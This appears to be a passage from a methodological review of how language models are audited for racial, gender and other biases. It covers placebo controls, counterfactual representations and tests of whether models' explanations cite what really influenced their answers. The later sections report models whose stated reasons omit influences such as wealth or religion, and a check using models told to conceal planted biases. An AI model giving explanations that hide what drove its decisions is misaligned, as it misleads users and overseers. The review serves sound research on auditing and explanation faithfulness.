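Switching the control lowers both estimates by 0.083, presumably because the extra sentence itself makes treatment more likely than a paraphrase does. Only the −0.087 estimate was significant under the tests used, which were one-sided and could detect only a disadvantage to non-white patients. The +0.117 estimate therefore had a p-value of 0.999, whereas a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001. The gap between Black and Asian patients is 0.121 with either control. Comparing the groups directly, with several wordings for each, would avoid this dependence on the control.

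*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compares race words with a placebo word in a selection task. Inserting "White" or "Black" changed the mean F1 score of five models by 0.025 and 0.102 respectively, while inserting "standing" in the same position changed it by −0.008. Both shifts remain positive after subtracting the placebo's. This comparison improves on the unsigned test by keeping the sign of each shift, but one placebo word can't show how much the effects of neutral words vary. Testing 20 neutral words could show whether a shift of 0.102 is unusual.

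Many audits have no such control. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which demographic prefixes changed 20.3% of six models' answers to MedQA questions. Paraphrases alone changed 6% to 14% of answers in the experiments above, so it is hard to know how much of the 20.3% is due to demographics.

Other features of an audit can matter as much as the wording. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and changed only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They also planted disparities of known size, and the audit's estimates tracked them, which makes the null result more convincing. But the models' preference for the first-listed candidate was as large as any demographic effect.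 The models also nearly always recognised transparent audits as audits, so they might behave differently with real applicants.

### Recovering known biases in biographies

Lemberger and Saillenfest also audited a classifier on Bias in Bios, using counterfactual representations (CFRs) instead of edited texts. The classifier, a logistic regression on BERT's representations, chooses among 28 occupations. They switched the gender in each representation and looked for errors that this corrected. For a wrong occupation F and a true occupation T, they compute

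rate = (texts that move from F to T) / (texts of occupation T that are classified correctly after the switch)

The highest rate for men was 38.46%, for interior designers misclassified as architects, followed by 33.33% for paralegals misclassified as attorneys. The highest rate for women was 10.77%, for surgeons misclassified as physicians. In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues identified 10 such pairs by swapping the gender words in the biographies, and the CFRs recovered 8 of them.

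Lemberger and Saillenfest call the swapped biographies a ground truth but concede in a footnote that they are flawed, because swapping gender words leaves other features correlated with gender unchanged. For example, a man's biography rewritten with "she" may still mention a fraternity. The swapped biographies are therefore acceptable for estimating the direct effect of the gender words, but not the total effect of gender.

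CFRs, by contrast, can change too much. They don't correct for the correlation between gender and occupation, so making an interior designer's representation more typical of women may also make it more typical of interior designers. The classifier would then correct its error even if it didn't use gender.

The two methods could agree on the pairs despite these problems. Architects and interior designers are easy to confuse and differ in their share of women, so almost any edit towards the average woman's biography could produce this pair. It would help to know how many of the 10 pairs one would find just by looking for similar occupations with different shares of women. The rates may also be based on few people, since 5 out of 13 gives 38.46%. Recovering 8 pairs shows that CFRs can help an auditor find plausible stereotypes, but it doesn't show that they estimate the effects accurately. Showing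 that would require comparing the two methods biography by biography.

### Checking the reasons a model gives

Estimated effects can also test whether a model's explanations mention what influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

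To do this systematically, they have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions with one concept removed or given another value. The explained model answers the original and each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the KL divergence between the two answer distributions, averaged over the versions. GPT-4o also judges how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite that concept.

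Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions in a Bayesian hierarchical model. For each possible answer, compared with a reference answer,

log-odds = α + β · I

β ~ Normal(0, σ), with one σ for each category of concepts

The indicator I is 1 for the rewritten question and 0 for the original. Concepts such as gender, race and wealth belong to the category "identity". If changes of identity matter in many questions, the estimate of σ is large and individual effects can be large too. Otherwise, the model shrinks them towards zero. The prior has a mean of zero because gender may favour different answers in different questions. A second hierarchical model shrinks the correlations for single questions towards their common mean, which is the score for the dataset.

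The table shows these scores for 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from MedQA, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. Individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that what the men were doing was ambiguous. But their actions had an effect of only 0.03, while their wealth had an effect of 0.64 and never appeared in the explanations. Without the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues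 suggest that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social groups, and that its explanations omit this.

Faithfulness scores can be misleading when no concept has much effect. On another question, about whether a wheelchair user or a jogger is productive, the three concepts had effects of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03 on GPT-4o's answers, yet its explanations scored 0.80 for faithfulness. KL divergence is never negative, so random variation alone produces small positive effects, and the method rescales the effects within each question before correlating them. The 0.80 therefore depends on differences that may be noise. A control that paraphrases the question without changing any concept would show whether an effect of 0.03 is larger than rewording alone produces.

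### How faulty rewrites change the verdict

Matton and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites for each dataset and found errors in 6% of the social bias rewrites and 10% of the medical ones. Each medical question has about ten rewrites, so if errors were independent, about two-thirds of the questions would have at least one faulty rewrite. They checked the rewrites behind the individual cases they present, but faulty ones elsewhere could still affect the scores for whole datasets.

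An incomplete edit makes a concept's effect look too small, so a truthful explanation that cites the concept looks like a rationalisation. Even a correct edit can have this result. In one medical question, a patient with anorexia calls herself fat and refuses meals. Removing the statement that she is anorexic had an effect of only 0.04 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its explanations always cited her eating disorder. Matton and colleagues point out that the model could still infer the disorder from the rest of the text.

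An edit that changes too much can instead make an explanation appear to hide an influence. In one question, GPT-4o was supposed to change two people's races but also changed their genders. Matton and colleagues noticed and renamed the concept. Such errors can also affect other questions through the shared σ. A large false effect of one identity concept raises the estimate of σ, so the statistical model pulls noisy effects of other identity concepts less strongly towards zero.

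### Hidden influences in newer models

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model proposes concepts that might affect the models' decisions and writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. Because a language model writes both versions, as in RATE, changes common to both should cancel. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed concepts because another language model found unintended changes in the edits.

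They use McNemar's test, which is signed. If b applications succeed only in the first version and c only in the second, out of n,

effect = (b − c) / n

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If a model is sensitive only to wording, its outputs should flip about equally often in both directions, which adds noise to the estimate but no bias.

Most of the effects they report are between 2 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effects of names in hiring or lending, but they tested different requests, and effects this small are easy to miss. If 10% of decisions flip, an effect of 3 points gives a z-score of 4.7 with 2,500 pairs but only 1.6 with 300.

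The loan result also shows why the direction of flips matters. With 2,500 applications, its p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. The flips make up 14% of decisions, the same share that paraphrases flipped in the 8-billion-parameter model on MedQA, so a comparison of flip rates might have missed the effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence unverbalised if the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flips. For religion, the figure was 12.4%. But if only the surplus of about 90 flips was due to religion, a model that cited religion every time it caused a flip would have done so in about 26% of cases, and the influence would still have been classed as unverbalised. The 12.4% figure does suggest that Claude often left religion out, but less often than a comparison with 100% would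 imply. In a separate check, the researchers used hidden instructions to give a model known biases, and their method detected 85% of the biases the model was told to conceal.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison as a training signal. It rewards a model for mentioning an inserted detail if and only if the detail changed the decision. When a neutral rewording would often have changed the decision too, this reward trains the model to cite the detail as the reason for a change that had little to do with the detail's meaning.
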